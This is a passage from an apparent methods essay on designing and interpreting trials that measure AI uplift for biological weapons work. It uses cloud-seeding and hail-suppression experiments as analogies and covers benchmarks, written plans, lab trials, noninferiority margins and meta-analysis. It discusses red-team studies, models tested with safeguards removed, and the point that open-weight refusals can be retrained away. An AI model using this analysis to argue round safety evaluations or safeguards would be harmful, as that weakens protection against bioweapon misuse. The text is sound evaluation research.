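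The Idaho and Wyoming results are compatible. The Idaho result is strong evidence that seeding from an aircraft can make snow in clouds that would otherwise produce little. The Wyoming result is weak evidence that ground generators produce a small gain over many storms, and fairly good evidence that they don't produce a very large one.

Israel's experience is a clearer case of good intermediate results followed by little gain in rainfall. Before the Israel 4 trial, scientists found that rain in the target area contained more silver, relative to aluminum from dust, than rain upwind of the seeding route, so the silver iodide was reaching the rain. Research flights also found plenty of supercooled water in the clouds there, which made them seem suitable for seeding. Yet Benjamini and colleagues found that the trial's estimated gain was only 1.8%. One possible reason, suggested by the flights,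 is that sea salt and ice falling from higher clouds were already seeding these clouds naturally, so the same rain might have fallen without the silver iodide.

### Benchmark questions, written plans and laboratory work

Uplift researchers have measured outcomes that resemble laboratory work to different degrees, and benchmark questions resemble it least. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, from the AI data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, used eight sets of biology tasks. They report a headline ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) and label the interval as one for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the ratio of success rates is closer to 3.4.

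Fifty-seven people took part. Ten with backgrounds outside science answered the written questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds mostly did one long coding task each. The ten supplied most of the answers, and they alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. We can learn a lot about those questions from hundreds of answers by ten people, but much less about how novices differ from one another.

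The scoring can also turn a modest gain into a large one. Several of the tests list statements and ask which are true, and an answer counts as correct only if every choice is right. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 60% of the time will get the whole question right 4.7% of the time. At 75% per statement, that rises to 17.8%, so a 1.25-fold gain on each statement becomes a 3.8-fold gain on the question. The AI arm also did better when Zhang and colleagues gave partial credit as a check, so the improvement is real, but its size depends heavily on how many statements a person has to judge correctly to get credit.

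On a test of molecular biology methods, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%, so some of the models' knowledge didn't make it into the novices' answers. The novices didn't always know when to trust a model, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

The exception among the eight was a long virology design exercise, on which people without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. Everyone received the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. The instructions also left out a required section. The result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help with long tasks, but it shows how much a gain can depend on what the control group already has.

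Benchmarks also become less useful as surrogates when scores near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* reports that models quickly approach perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests in this area. A new model then can't score much higher than the last one, even if it is much more useful in a laboratory.

Written plans are closer to the outcome because participants must combine many steps. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic's trials used groups of 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that the group with Claude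 Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group.

With nine people per arm, a trial has 80% power only for differences of at least about 1.4 standard deviations, so the ratio is imprecise. The control group's average also limits the ratio, because no plan can score above 100%. If the control group averages 50%, the ratio cannot exceed 2, however good the model is. A ratio of 2.53 is possible only if the control group averages below 40%.

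A bigger problem is that rubrics add up points across steps, even though a real project's chance of success comes from multiplying the chances that each step works. A plan that gets nine out of ten steps right may score 90% and still be certain to fail. In an earlier trial, which Anthropic described in March 2025, even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Researchers should therefore report the number of plans with no fatal errors as well as the average score.

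Anthropic later ran trials with trained biologists. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a 1.97-fold gain on a written virology task. In 2026, biologists with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 of the available score and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a ratio of 1.7. Graders considered none of the plans fully viable. The falling ratios don't mean that the models became less useful, because the participants and tasks changed and experts start from a higher baseline. These models are also no longer the newest. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Opus 5 and described Claude Fable 5 as the company's most capable model on general release.

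RAND's 2024 red-team study is now mainly of historical interest. It compared attack plans from 12 teams of three people. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two models. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Participants also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the study tested the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge.

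| Outcome | Participants | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Novices | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.4 |
| Long virology design exercise | Novices | 58% | 53% | 0.9 |
| Graded plan, Claude Opus 4 | Contractors | not shown | not shown | 2.53 |
| Graded plan, Claude Mythos Preview | Biologists | 0.37 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| Cell culture in a laboratory | Novices | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
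| Three core laboratory tasks | Novices | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The last two rows come from the Active Site trial. The gains look smaller as the tasks get closer to laboratory work, but most of these studies differ in so many ways that the pattern could have other causes. The fairest comparison is between the benchmark study and Active Site, since both gave novices models from mid-2025. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the laboratory sequence by 4.16, as in the benchmark study, about 23% of Active Site's AI arm would have finished. That is a risk ratio of 3.4, above the trial's upper limit of 2.62. The low end of the benchmark interval, an odds ratio of 2.63, would give a risk ratio of 2.4, which is below that limit. So the full benchmark gain probably did not extend to finishing the laboratory sequence, but a substantial part of it might have.

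### The dispute over tacit knowledge

A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) argues from the history of weapons programs that a lack of this knowledge, and of organizations that preserve it, limited those programs even when they had money and written instructions. If that is right, a model that supplies more written instructions will improve answers and plans much more than laboratory results.

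In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 SecureBio article, Jia, Bostock and Mak object that the term “tacit knowledge” combines skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole protocol or recognize a common failure in weeks to months. They estimate that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier but think that critics exaggerate the difficulty of basic laboratory work. As evidence, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual genetic engineering competition.

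These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but they are weaker evidence about someone working alone, because students usually have teachers, classmates to copy, and equipment that someone else maintains. The Active Site trial is more relevant because its novices had no instructors. After eight weeks, 78% of the internet arm could pipette accurately and 55% could grow cells, which supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Far fewer completed the cloning and virus tasks.

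Gaps in both tacit and explicit knowledge seem to have contributed to those failures. The later study of chat transcripts found that about half of the AI arm's cloning attempts used the wrong materials or method, which is a mistake in explicit knowledge. But more than half of the people who chose correctly still failed at the bench.

How people used the models may have mattered too. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video can show hand movements that text can't. About 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image to a model. A model given a photograph of a failed culture can supply some of the judgment a supervisor would, so the limits of what models can teach may change.

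A trial could separate the explanations by randomizing both training and access to an AI model. Half the participants would get two weeks of supervised practice in basic techniques, and then half of the trained group and half of the untrained group would get the model. If a lack of hand skills blocks the benefit of AI, the model should help trained people much more than untrained ones. Otherwise, it should help both groups about equally. The drawback is that detecting a difference between two uplifts takes about four times as many people as detecting an average uplift of the same size.

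### When a surrogate is good enough

A surrogate can predict the outcome without being a good substitute for it. Irregular heartbeats predicted death, and good plans probably predict success in the laboratory, but the treatment can change the surrogate without changing the outcome in the same way. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test, which requires that people with the same surrogate result have the same chance of the final outcome whether or not they had the treatment.

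Written plans could easily fail that test. Suppose that 20% of the internet arm write a good plan. Of those people, 30% later succeed in the laboratory, compared with 5% of everyone else, so the arm's overall success rate is 10%. In the AI arm, 50% write a good plan. If the same success rates applied to people with and without good plans, 17.5% of the AI arm would succeed. But perhaps the model wrote many of the good plans, and only 15% of the people with good plans can carry them out. Then the AI arm's overall success rate is also 10%, and the uplift in planning has not improved the final outcome. Zhang and colleagues found that answers in their AI arm often contained text written by a model, so this is a realistic concern.

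To validate a surrogate, researchers need to measure it and the final outcome in the same people. Every laboratory trial could begin by asking participants to write a short plan for the harmless task ahead, and blinded experts could score the plans. Researchers could then check whether a given score predicts the same success rate in both arms. One trial will rarely have enough successes for this check, and comparing people with equal scores loses the randomization. A better test would check whether, across many trials, the ones with the largest gains in planning also have the largest gains in the laboratory, but uplift research has far too few trials for that so far.

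Some uses of intermediate measures need less validation. If every route to the outcome requires one step, and only 2% of people with AI complete it, then no more than 2% of similar people with the same time and tools can achieve the outcome. A surrogate is also safer when the model can't affect the remaining steps and researchers already know how often people complete them. Researchers can then multiply the measured gain by those completion rates, as the Wyoming team did with the share of precipitation from seedable clouds.

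An unvalidated surrogate can still justify a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards after internal tests. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model advised novices more effectively than earlier models had in those tests. Nobody had shown that those novices could do more in a laboratory as a result. Waiting for a laboratory trial would have taken months, and the trial might have been too small to show an effect.

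Researchers also need to repeat the validation as models change. A plan score that predicted little in 2025, when novices often got stuck at the bench, may predict much more once models can guide people through the practical work.

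## Showing that risk is low or that a safeguard works

Most of the studies described so far looked for uplift, but a company preparing to release a model usually wants to show that uplift is negligible or that a safeguard has reduced it. An ordinary trial can't show this by finding no significant effect, because the easiest way to get that result is to recruit too few people to detect a real one. The invented trial with 100 people per arm misses a rise from 20% to 28% about three times in four, and one with 20 per arm would miss it about nine times in ten.

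### Testing against a margin

A noninferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim that uplift is negligible. Researchers first set a margin, the largest uplift they would still call negligible. They then calculate an upper confidence limit for the uplift, and call the uplift negligible only if that limit is below the margin. For a one-sided 5% test, the limit is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. An equivalence test also checks that the model doesn't make attackers less capable by more than a set margin. Safety researchers rarely need this second check, because a drop in attackers' capability isn't a safety concern.

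If the model truly adds nothing, the number of people needed in each arm is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin².

At the 6.6% success rate of Active Site's internet arm, a study needs about 305 people per arm to rule out a rise of 5 percentage points with 80% power (2.49² × 2 × 0.066 × 0.934 / 0.05²). The table gives sample sizes for other margins, and for a model that really adds one percentage point.

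| Margin (percentage points) | People per arm if true uplift is 0 | People per arm if true uplift is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 100 |
| 5 | 305 | 510 |
| 3 | 850 | 2,040 |
| 2 | 1,910 | 8,150 |
| 1 | 7,620 | No number is enough |

Active Site's trial had about 77 people per arm, enough to rule out a rise of 10 points. It came close to ruling out a rise of 5 points, because slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. The method that reproduces the trial's published interval gives a one-sided upper limit of 5.4 points, while the simpler formula gives 4.9, so researchers who had not chosen a method in advance could have reported either a pass or a failure at 5 points.

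The margin should depend on the harm at stake. If 20 groups attempt a task, a margin of 5 percentage points allows one extra success on average, which may be tolerable for some crimes but not for a pandemic. The baseline matters too, since an increase of 5 points would multiply a 6.6% success rate by about 1.8 and a 1% success rate by 6. For the worst outcomes, a defensible margin is so small that no affordable trial could test it, and a company would need other evidence as well, such as proof that people can't complete a step that every route requires.

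Anything that makes the arms more alike helps a model pass a noninferiority test. People in the internet arm may secretly use AI, people in the AI arm may ignore the model, or the task may be so hard that everyone fails. Intention-to-treat analysis is conservative when researchers are looking for an effect, but it is lenient here. Researchers should also report results for people who used the model as intended. They could add a small group that gets help known to work, such as a human supervisor. If even that group does no better than the internet arm, the trial can't detect uplift, so its reassuring result is weak evidence that risk is low.

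### When nobody succeeds

Suppose none of 77 people with a model completes a task. The 95% upper limit on the true success rate is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁷⁷ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.8%.

A quick approximation of the limit is 3 divided by the number of people, here 3.9%. Getting the limit below 1% takes about 300 people with no successes, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the true rate were 3.8%, about four out of 100 similar people who tried would succeed.

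A trial with no successes in either arm provides almost no information about the ratio of the two success rates. If a model raised the success rate from 0.1% to 3%, a thirtyfold increase, a trial with 77 people per arm would have a 9% chance of producing no successes in either arm. The limit also applies only to people like the participants, with the same model and the same amount of time, and real attackers may be more persistent than paid volunteers.

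### Hail suppression

Cloud seeders faced a similar problem when they tried to reduce rare damage instead of increasing rain. Hailstones grow by collecting supercooled water. Soviet scientists argued that seeding a storm with silver iodide would create many more small ice particles, which would share the water and stay small. Burtsev, an official of the Soviet weather modification agency, reported that the program protected 6.5 million hectares in 1979 and had cut crop losses from hail by more than 70% on average. In the United States, Changnon and Morgan reported that hail suppression had covered up to 170,000 square kilometers of the Great Plains since 1972.

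Much of the evidence for these programs came from comparing losses before and after seeding began. Markó, Söver and Simeonov, for example, used historical crop insurance records to estimate the benefit of East European programs, and acknowledged that other researchers had criticized such evaluations. Hail varies too much from year to year for this method to be reliable. The US National Hail Research Experiment had 22 hail days in the summer of 1972 and six in 1973, according to *NCAR's assault on the hail problem* (Rabson, 1999), a group interview with people who had worked on the experiment. Anyone who had started seeding in 1973 and compared the two summers would have seen a 73% drop in hail days.

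The National Center for Atmospheric Research ran that experiment in northeast Colorado to test the Soviet claims. From 1972 to 1974, researchers randomly selected about half of the days with a high potential for hail, and aircraft seeded the storms on those days. David Atlas, the project's second director, told Rabson that at one point he had about 34 hailstorms to compare. The seeded storms produced less hail, but moving one storm to the other group would have reversed the result. The researchers found that 20% of the storms produced 80% of the hail, so about seven of the 34 largely determined the outcome.

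The final analysis, *Results of a Randomized Hail Suppression Experiment in Northeast Colorado* (1979), detected no effect at the 10% significance level, although seeded days generally had more hail and rain than control days. In *Results of a Randomized Hail Suppression Experiment in Northeast Colorado. Part IX*, Foote, Knight and Summers (1979) gave 90% confidence limits from a 60% reduction in hail to a 500% increase, depending on the test, and concluded that they could say nothing about the effect of seeding. The project had stopped seeding two years early, partly because a study of one very large storm suggested that seeding might make its hail worse.

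Switzerland, France and Italy then tested the Soviet method with Soviet rockets. Their experiment, Grossversuch IV, ran in central Switzerland from 1977 to 1982, with 37 seeded days and 46 control days. Crews were supposed to fire a rocket every five minutes into any storm cell with a strong enough radar echo. According to Radinović's *Some Comments on the Grossversuch IV Hail Suppression Experiment*, the organizers planned a five-year experiment so that they could detect a 60% reduction in the energy of falling hail.

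| | US experiment | Grossversuch IV |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized seeding | 1972–1974 | 1977–1982 |
| Share of intended seeding carried out | 46% | About half |
| 90% limits for the change in hail | −60% to +500% (mass) | −30% to a tenfold increase (energy, from radar) |

Neither experiment could show that seeding worked, did nothing or was harmless, but both intervals exclude a 70% reduction. An interval can be too wide to establish a small effect and still rule out a very large one. Radinović, a meteorologist in Belgrade, objected that the Swiss experiment was a poor test of the Soviet method. The area was only about 15 km wide, so storms often crossed it in 15 to 30 minutes. Hail that had formed outside could fall inside, and any benefit of seeding could appear farther downwind. For this reason, the Soviet instructions were to seed in a boundary zone around the protected area. These problems,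 together with the missing rockets, could have hidden a real benefit, but they don't make the operational claims any better supported.

*A Re-Evaluation of the Swiss Hail Suppression Experiment Using Permutation Techniques* (2021) estimated that seeding had tripled hail energy (p = 0.004), based on how fully crews had seeded each storm cell instead of counting every cell on a seeding day as seeded. But the experiment had randomized only which days to seed, not how fully each cell was seeded. Crews may have had time to seed long-lived storms but missed short ones, which would make heavy seeding look harmful. The increase remained when the re-analysis excluded cells that lasted less than 15 minutes, which partly answers this objection. It was no longer significant when every cell was counted as assigned. The tripling therefore needs further testing, but it is a good reason not to assume that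 hail seeding is safe.

The re-analysis also contains an objection to the original test's use of logarithms, illustrated with an invented example. Of 120 seeded cells, 100 produce no hail and 20 produce 3,000 units each. Of 120 unseeded cells, 20 produce none and 100 produce 150 each. Seeding quadruples the average amount of hail, from 125 to 500 units, but cuts the average logarithm by about two-thirds. Similarly, if an AI safeguard stops most casual users but leaves the few capable ones unaffected, or drives them to a better tool, the typical score will fall while the danger stays the same or grows.

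### Comparing treatments when nobody will go without

When farmers won't accept leaving some storms untreated, Gabriel and Changnon's piggyback designs compare versions of the treatment, such as two silver iodide solutions. The staff first declare that a storm qualifies. A store manager then opens a numbered envelope in private and hands over the solution it specifies in an unmarked container, so neither the pilots nor the people who collect the rainfall data know which one it is.

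Comparing two versions of a treatment gives lower power than comparing treatment with no treatment, because the two versions usually differ less. In Gabriel and Changnon's example, an experiment with untreated controls needs eight years to have 95% power to detect a 20% gain in rain. If two versions differ by 14%, comparing them takes 16 years. A single null result is also ambiguous, because both versions may work equally well or neither may work. A series of null results across very different doses and methods would be a better reason to doubt that seeding works at all. Farmers might also agree to leave 20% of storms unseeded, with the rest divided equally among four doses from 300 to 3,000 grams an hour.

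An AI company can't responsibly switch off a public product's safeguards for a random half of users, but it can randomly assign accounts to two safeguard settings. Suppose 20% of harmful attempts would succeed with no safeguards, 4% with the current setting and 2% with a stricter one. The company would need about 35 attempts per arm to show that the stricter setting is better than no safeguards, but about 900 to show that it is better than the current setting. The company also can't count harmful attempts that it fails to recognize, so it would do better to have testers make a known number of attempts under each setting.

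A study with vetted participants can include a group that uses the model without safeguards, which a public product can't. Active Site, for example, switched off the safety classifiers on the models it gave its AI arm. If it had added a third arm with the classifiers on, it could have measured how much of any uplift the classifiers removed, although a trial of that size would have detected only a very large difference.

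### Amazon's retest

After the Amazon-led planning study reported material uplift for radiological plans, Amazon trained the model on adversarial examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test with the same framework. They don't give the retest's estimates or number of participants in the main text of their paper.

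Retesting before wider release was sensible, but the framework's rule is designed to detect uplift, not to show that it is small. A score counts as evidence of uplift only if two comparisons are both significant. If the changes to the model had done nothing, and each comparison independently had an 80% chance of detecting the original effect, the model would still pass on that score 36% of the time. With half as many participants and a correction for 24 scores, that would rise to about 86%.

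The retest would probably have looked better even without any mitigation, because the radiological field stood out among the four fields, and extreme results are usually partly due to chance. To test whether the safeguards caused the improvement, Amazon could have randomly assigned new participants to the original model, the modified model or the internet alone, and run all three groups at the same time.

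A retest could use the framework's minimum for material uplift, 10% of a score's range, as its margin. On a ten-point scale, the model would then pass only if the upper confidence limit for uplift was below one point. The original radiological comparison used 35 plans written with the model and 85 written without it. With the same numbers of plans and a standard deviation of two points, this test would have about 80% power for one score.

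Showing that uplift is negligible on all 24 scores would be harder. Researchers don't need to correct for multiple tests, because the model has to pass all of them, but a harmless model then has 24 chances to fail. If the scores were independent and each test had 80% power, a harmless model would pass all 24 only 0.5% of the time. The chance is higher than that when the scores are related. Raising the power of each test to 99% would take about two and a half times as many people.

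### Crediting the right layer

A request to an AI assistant may pass through several safeguards. The company that provides the model may refuse it. If it doesn't, a controller added by the assistant's developer may warn the user, remove part of the answer or refuse. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) asks which layer is responsible for the final result. Mahato uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark results and blocking rates compared with a stated reference condition, not a change in what people can do.

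Mahato used pairs of biology requests, one with possible harmful uses and one benign. Selectivity is the share of potentially harmful requests on which the system intervenes minus the share of benign ones. It divides exactly into two parts:

total selectivity = provider's selectivity + selectivity added downstream.

In one test, 47 pairs went to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, followed by one of two controllers.

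| Safeguards | Harmful requests stopped | Benign requests stopped | Selectivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | +55.3 |
| Provider and word-pattern controller | 47 of 47 | 21 of 47 | +55.3 |
| Provider and Gemini moderator | 47 of 47 | 23 of 47 | +51.1 |

The first controller added nothing and the second subtracted 4.3 points, although both appear to work well if you look only at the last two rows. The provider had already refused every potentially harmful request, so neither controller was tested on its ability to stop one. The controllers might matter if the provider relaxed its policy or a user found a way around it. If the requests were a random sample of a larger set, even 47 refusals out of 47 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%.

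A second test used 104 new pairs. The provider refused 92 of the potentially harmful requests and 31 of the benign ones. The word-pattern controller stopped three additional harmful requests and no additional benign ones, while the Gemini moderator stopped 11 additional benign requests and no additional harmful ones.

Mahato had also required that the upper confidence limit for the share of benign requests stopped be no higher than 20%. This is the right form of test, because a small sample makes it harder to pass. Both systems failed, with upper limits of 41% and 52%. No controller could have made them pass, since the provider alone had stopped 30% of the benign requests. The US hail researchers also considered side effects, and calculated that suppressing 15% of the hail would have no net value if it also removed 3% of the total precipitation.

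It is easier to measure whether a safeguard stops a request than whether it makes an answer safe. Mahato tried to use AI models to judge whether edited answers contained less hazardous information, but in controlled tests the models identified the direction of a change only 36% to 59% of the time, short of the required 90%. Mahato therefore draws no conclusion about what hazardous information the edited answers still contain. To find out whether the safeguards reduce uplift, researchers would need to give people access to the model with each safeguard layer on and off.

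### The Beam trial

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of Beam, the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten could use only a pre-launch version of Beam, and the other ten could use only Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. An expert scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

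The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points, about 16 times the Beam group's 0.4, but both medians were zero. Each group had ten people, and only three of the twenty scored above zero. Two of them had Kimi and scored about 56 and 10, and the third had Beam and scored about 4. If the models made no difference and people were assigned to them at random, the two highest scorers would both have landed in the Kimi group 24% of the time, so the one-sided p-value is 0.24.

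Reflection acknowledged that the sample was small and that one outlier had a large influence, and it treated the trial as one input among several. But it concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". This doesn't follow, because the trial had no internet-only group and so can't estimate uplift for either model. One of the ten people using Beam scored above zero, so the true share of such users who would do so could be as high as 39%.

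The averages also hide the most important result. One participant in 20 produced about 80% of the points, a more extreme version of the pattern in Colorado hail. This novice got more than half the available score in five hours, which might be due to an accident of grading, unusual ability, or a good way of using the model. Researchers should examine the case closely, not just treat it as an outlier.

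Beam may not be the less capable model. It scored 52% and 61% on two written tests of virology and pathogen knowledge, while Kimi K3 scored 50.5% and 60%. In another test, Beam was much more likely to refuse high-risk biology requests, which may explain some of the zeros. Refusals offer limited protection in an open-weight model because users can retrain it not to refuse, so a trial meant to support the release of such a model should include a version without refusals.

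A larger trial could test whether Beam is meaningfully more helpful than Kimi. If 15% of people score above zero with each model, the trial would need about 160 people per arm to have 80% power to rule out a rise of 10 percentage points.

### Less risk than what?

Reflection compared Beam with another open model because it judges marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what is already available. Gupta and colleagues used a conventional search engine as their baseline. A company could also use its own previous model. "No added risk" means something different with each baseline, so the same model can pass against one and fail against another.

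Suppose 12% of novices complete a task with a new model, and the margin is 5 percentage points. For simplicity, we treat the rates as known exactly.

| Baseline | Success rate | Added by the new model | Within the margin? | What passing would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 5% | 7 points | No | The model helps little more than a search engine |
| Company's older model | 8% | 4 points | Yes | The release adds little to what the company already offers |
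| Existing open model | 11% | 1 point | Yes | The release adds little to what anyone can download |

The internet baseline measures the model's whole contribution. It suits a safety framework meant to determine whether a model gives dangerous help at all. But it overstates the effect of one release if attackers already have a good alternative.

An older model is a useful baseline for deciding whether an upgrade needs new safeguards. But passing this comparison doesn't show that the older model was safe, and the company could still withdraw or restrict that older model. If the older model has strong safeguards and the new one is tested without them, the result also reflects the difference in safeguards as well as the difference in capability.

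There is a good reason to use an open-model baseline. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so withholding an equally capable one may not reduce what attackers can do. But models with equal scores can pose different risks. Reflection says that Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many comparable models, which could make it available to more people. A trial that gives every participant free access can't measure this effect.

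Comparing each new model only with the latest one also lets risk build up over time. If five developers in turn release models that each raise the success rate by 3 points over the previous model, every model stays within a 5-point margin, but the total increase is 15 points. Including the same internet-only arm in every study would reveal that increase.

For a release decision, the most informative trial would have three arms: the internet alone, the internet with the best available open model, and the internet with the new model. This takes 50% more people than a two-arm trial with groups of the same size, but it measures both the total uplift and the part that the new model adds. If the open model gives clear uplift over the internet alone, we also know the trial can detect uplift, which makes a finding of only a small difference between the two models much more convincing.

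## Combining studies and deciding before the answer is certain

Most uplift trials so far have been too small either to find a modest effect or to rule one out. Researchers can try to get around this by adding studies together. A meta-analysis averages the estimates from several studies and gives the most precise ones the most weight:

pooled estimate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with standard error 1/√(Σ wᵢ), where wᵢ = 1/sᵢ².

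Here yᵢ is one study's estimate and sᵢ is its standard error. For success rates, yᵢ is usually the logarithm of the risk ratio, so a doubling and a halving are equally far from no effect. If k studies all have standard error s, the pooled standard error is s/√k.

### Twenty trials of the same size

Hong and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the risk ratio on Active Site's primary endpoint. On the log scale, that is −1.43 to 0.96, a width of 2.39. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is about 0.61.

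A true ratio of 1.4 is 0.336 on the log scale. For 80% power in a one-sided 5% test, that effect must be 2.49 standard errors from zero, so the pooled standard error can't be more than 0.135. One trial of 153 people has a standard error of about 0.61, so reaching that precision takes (0.61/0.135)², or about 20 such trials. A two-sided test would take about 26. The usual sample-size formula gives the equivalent of 17 trials instead of 20 for the one-sided test, because it counts the extra successes the AI arm would have if the ratio were 1.4.

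The number of successes matters more here than the number of people. By the same arithmetic, the ten-person pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, with four successes on the first attempt, would get about 40% as much weight as Active Site's trial, with nine. (The formula is unreliable for counts this small, but the point holds.)

In a personal post for METR, a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial puts its cost at $1.9 million and proposes running such trials about twice a year. At that cost and pace, twenty trials would cost $38 million and take about ten years.

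### Getting more from each trial

A single trial with 3,100 people would be about as precise as 20 separate ones, and researchers would pay the fixed costs only once. The METR post says most of the costs were fixed. If $1.3 million of the $1.9 million was fixed, the large trial would cost about $13 million, although that many people would also need much more laboratory space.

Studies can also need fewer participants if they measure a step that more people complete. Raising the success rate from 6.6% to 9.2% multiplies the odds by 1.44. The same odds ratio would raise success in cell culture from 55% to 64%. Researchers could detect that increase with about 385 people per arm instead of 1,290. The drawback is that cell culture is only one of the steps an attacker would need.

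Researchers who want to test several models can share a control arm. Three separate trials with 77 people per arm need 462 people, while one trial with three AI arms and a shared internet arm needs 308. Putting about 105 people in the internet arm and about 61 in each AI arm reduces the total to 287. But if the internet arm happens to do badly, all three models will look more helpful than they are.

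According to the METR post, adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. This is true if everyone in the AI arm can use every model, as in the Active Site study, but then researchers can't tell which model helped. To measure each model's uplift, they need a separate arm for each one.

Researchers can also stop a study early if the answer is already clear. But testing the accumulating data five times at even intervals, each time at the ordinary 5% level, would raise the false positive rate to about 14%, so a sequential design sets stricter thresholds in advance, as Israel 4 did. One version, named after the statistician Stuart Pocock, uses the same threshold for every test. With two tests, that threshold is a two-sided p-value of 0.029.

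In a two-look Pocock trial, researchers analyze the data halfway through and again at the end, and can stop at the halfway point if the effect is already clear. To keep 80% power, they have to plan for 11% more people than in an ordinary trial. If the effect is as large as planned, the trial will stop halfway 46% of the time and use 15% fewer people on average than an ordinary one. If the effect is twice as large as planned, it will almost always stop halfway and use 43% fewer on average. If there is no effect, it will rarely stop early unless the researchers also set a rule for stopping when an effect looks unlikely. Participants in any such design have to start in waves.

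### Fixed and random effects

The pooling formula above uses a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. A random-effects model assumes instead that the true effect varies between studies, with standard deviation τ, and weights each study by 1/(sᵢ² + τ²). The table compares the two models on three invented studies.

| Study | Risk ratio | Standard error (log scale) | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
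|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.1 | 0.15 | 72% | 44% |
| Medium | 1.6 | 0.30 | 18% | 32% |
| Small | 3.0 | 0.40 | 10% | 24% |
| Pooled ratio (95% interval) | | | 1.30 (1.01 to 1.67) | 1.58 (0.92 to 2.72) |

Only the fixed-effect result is significant. The random-effects interval is wider because it allows for real differences between the studies, whose estimated standard deviation (τ) is about 0.39. Three studies are far too few to estimate τ well, so even the wider interval understates the uncertainty.

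Real differences between studies also limit what we can learn from one very large trial. If τ is 0.3, researchers need at least five separate studies to detect an average ratio of 1.4, no matter how many people are in each. We would learn a lot about one set of tasks and models from a single trial of 3,100 people, but much less about uplift in general.

Many studies have measured how people perform with AI, but their results vary widely. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which AI agents find the papers, extract the results and update the estimates. In October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). The interval is narrow, but about 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than sampling error,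 so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

Uplift studies vary at least as much. Pooling the benchmark study by Zhang and colleagues (odds ratio 4.16) with Active Site's primary endpoint (odds ratio 0.78) in a fixed-effect model would give 3.5 (2.2 to 5.4), which applies to neither benchmark questions nor laboratory work. The benchmark study would get 89% of the weight because answers to questions are easy to collect, although answering them is further than laboratory work from what an attacker has to do.

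*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting every finding in a standard form that gives the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the study period, and the estimate with its interval. This would at least show which studies are similar enough to combine.

### Missing studies

Pooling makes false findings more convincing if researchers publish only the results they like. Suppose 40 small trials test a model that gives no uplift, each with a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale, and only the significant increases get published. On average, two trials would be published, with a typical risk ratio of about 1.9. A meta-analysis of those two would find the same ratio with a p-value of about 0.002, which is stronger apparent evidence of uplift than either trial gave alone.

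One warning sign is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, since a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in the benefit of AI over people alone (p < 0.001). A standard correction that fills in apparently missing studies added none, but they acknowledge that this isn't conclusive. Small experiments might also produce larger effects for real reasons, such as closer supervision.

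The meta-analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers. The same rule would exclude most uplift studies, which tend to appear as preprints or company reports. Uplift studies that are never released could also bias the average in either direction, because academics may lose interest in null results and companies may prefer not to publish alarming ones. A public register of trials, filled in before they start, would show how many never reported results.

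### When each trial tests a different model

Even a complete set of twenty otherwise identical trials, run over ten years, would mix many generations of AI models, a problem that cloud seeders never faced. Active Site's trial alone mixed several, because participants in its AI arm got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before.

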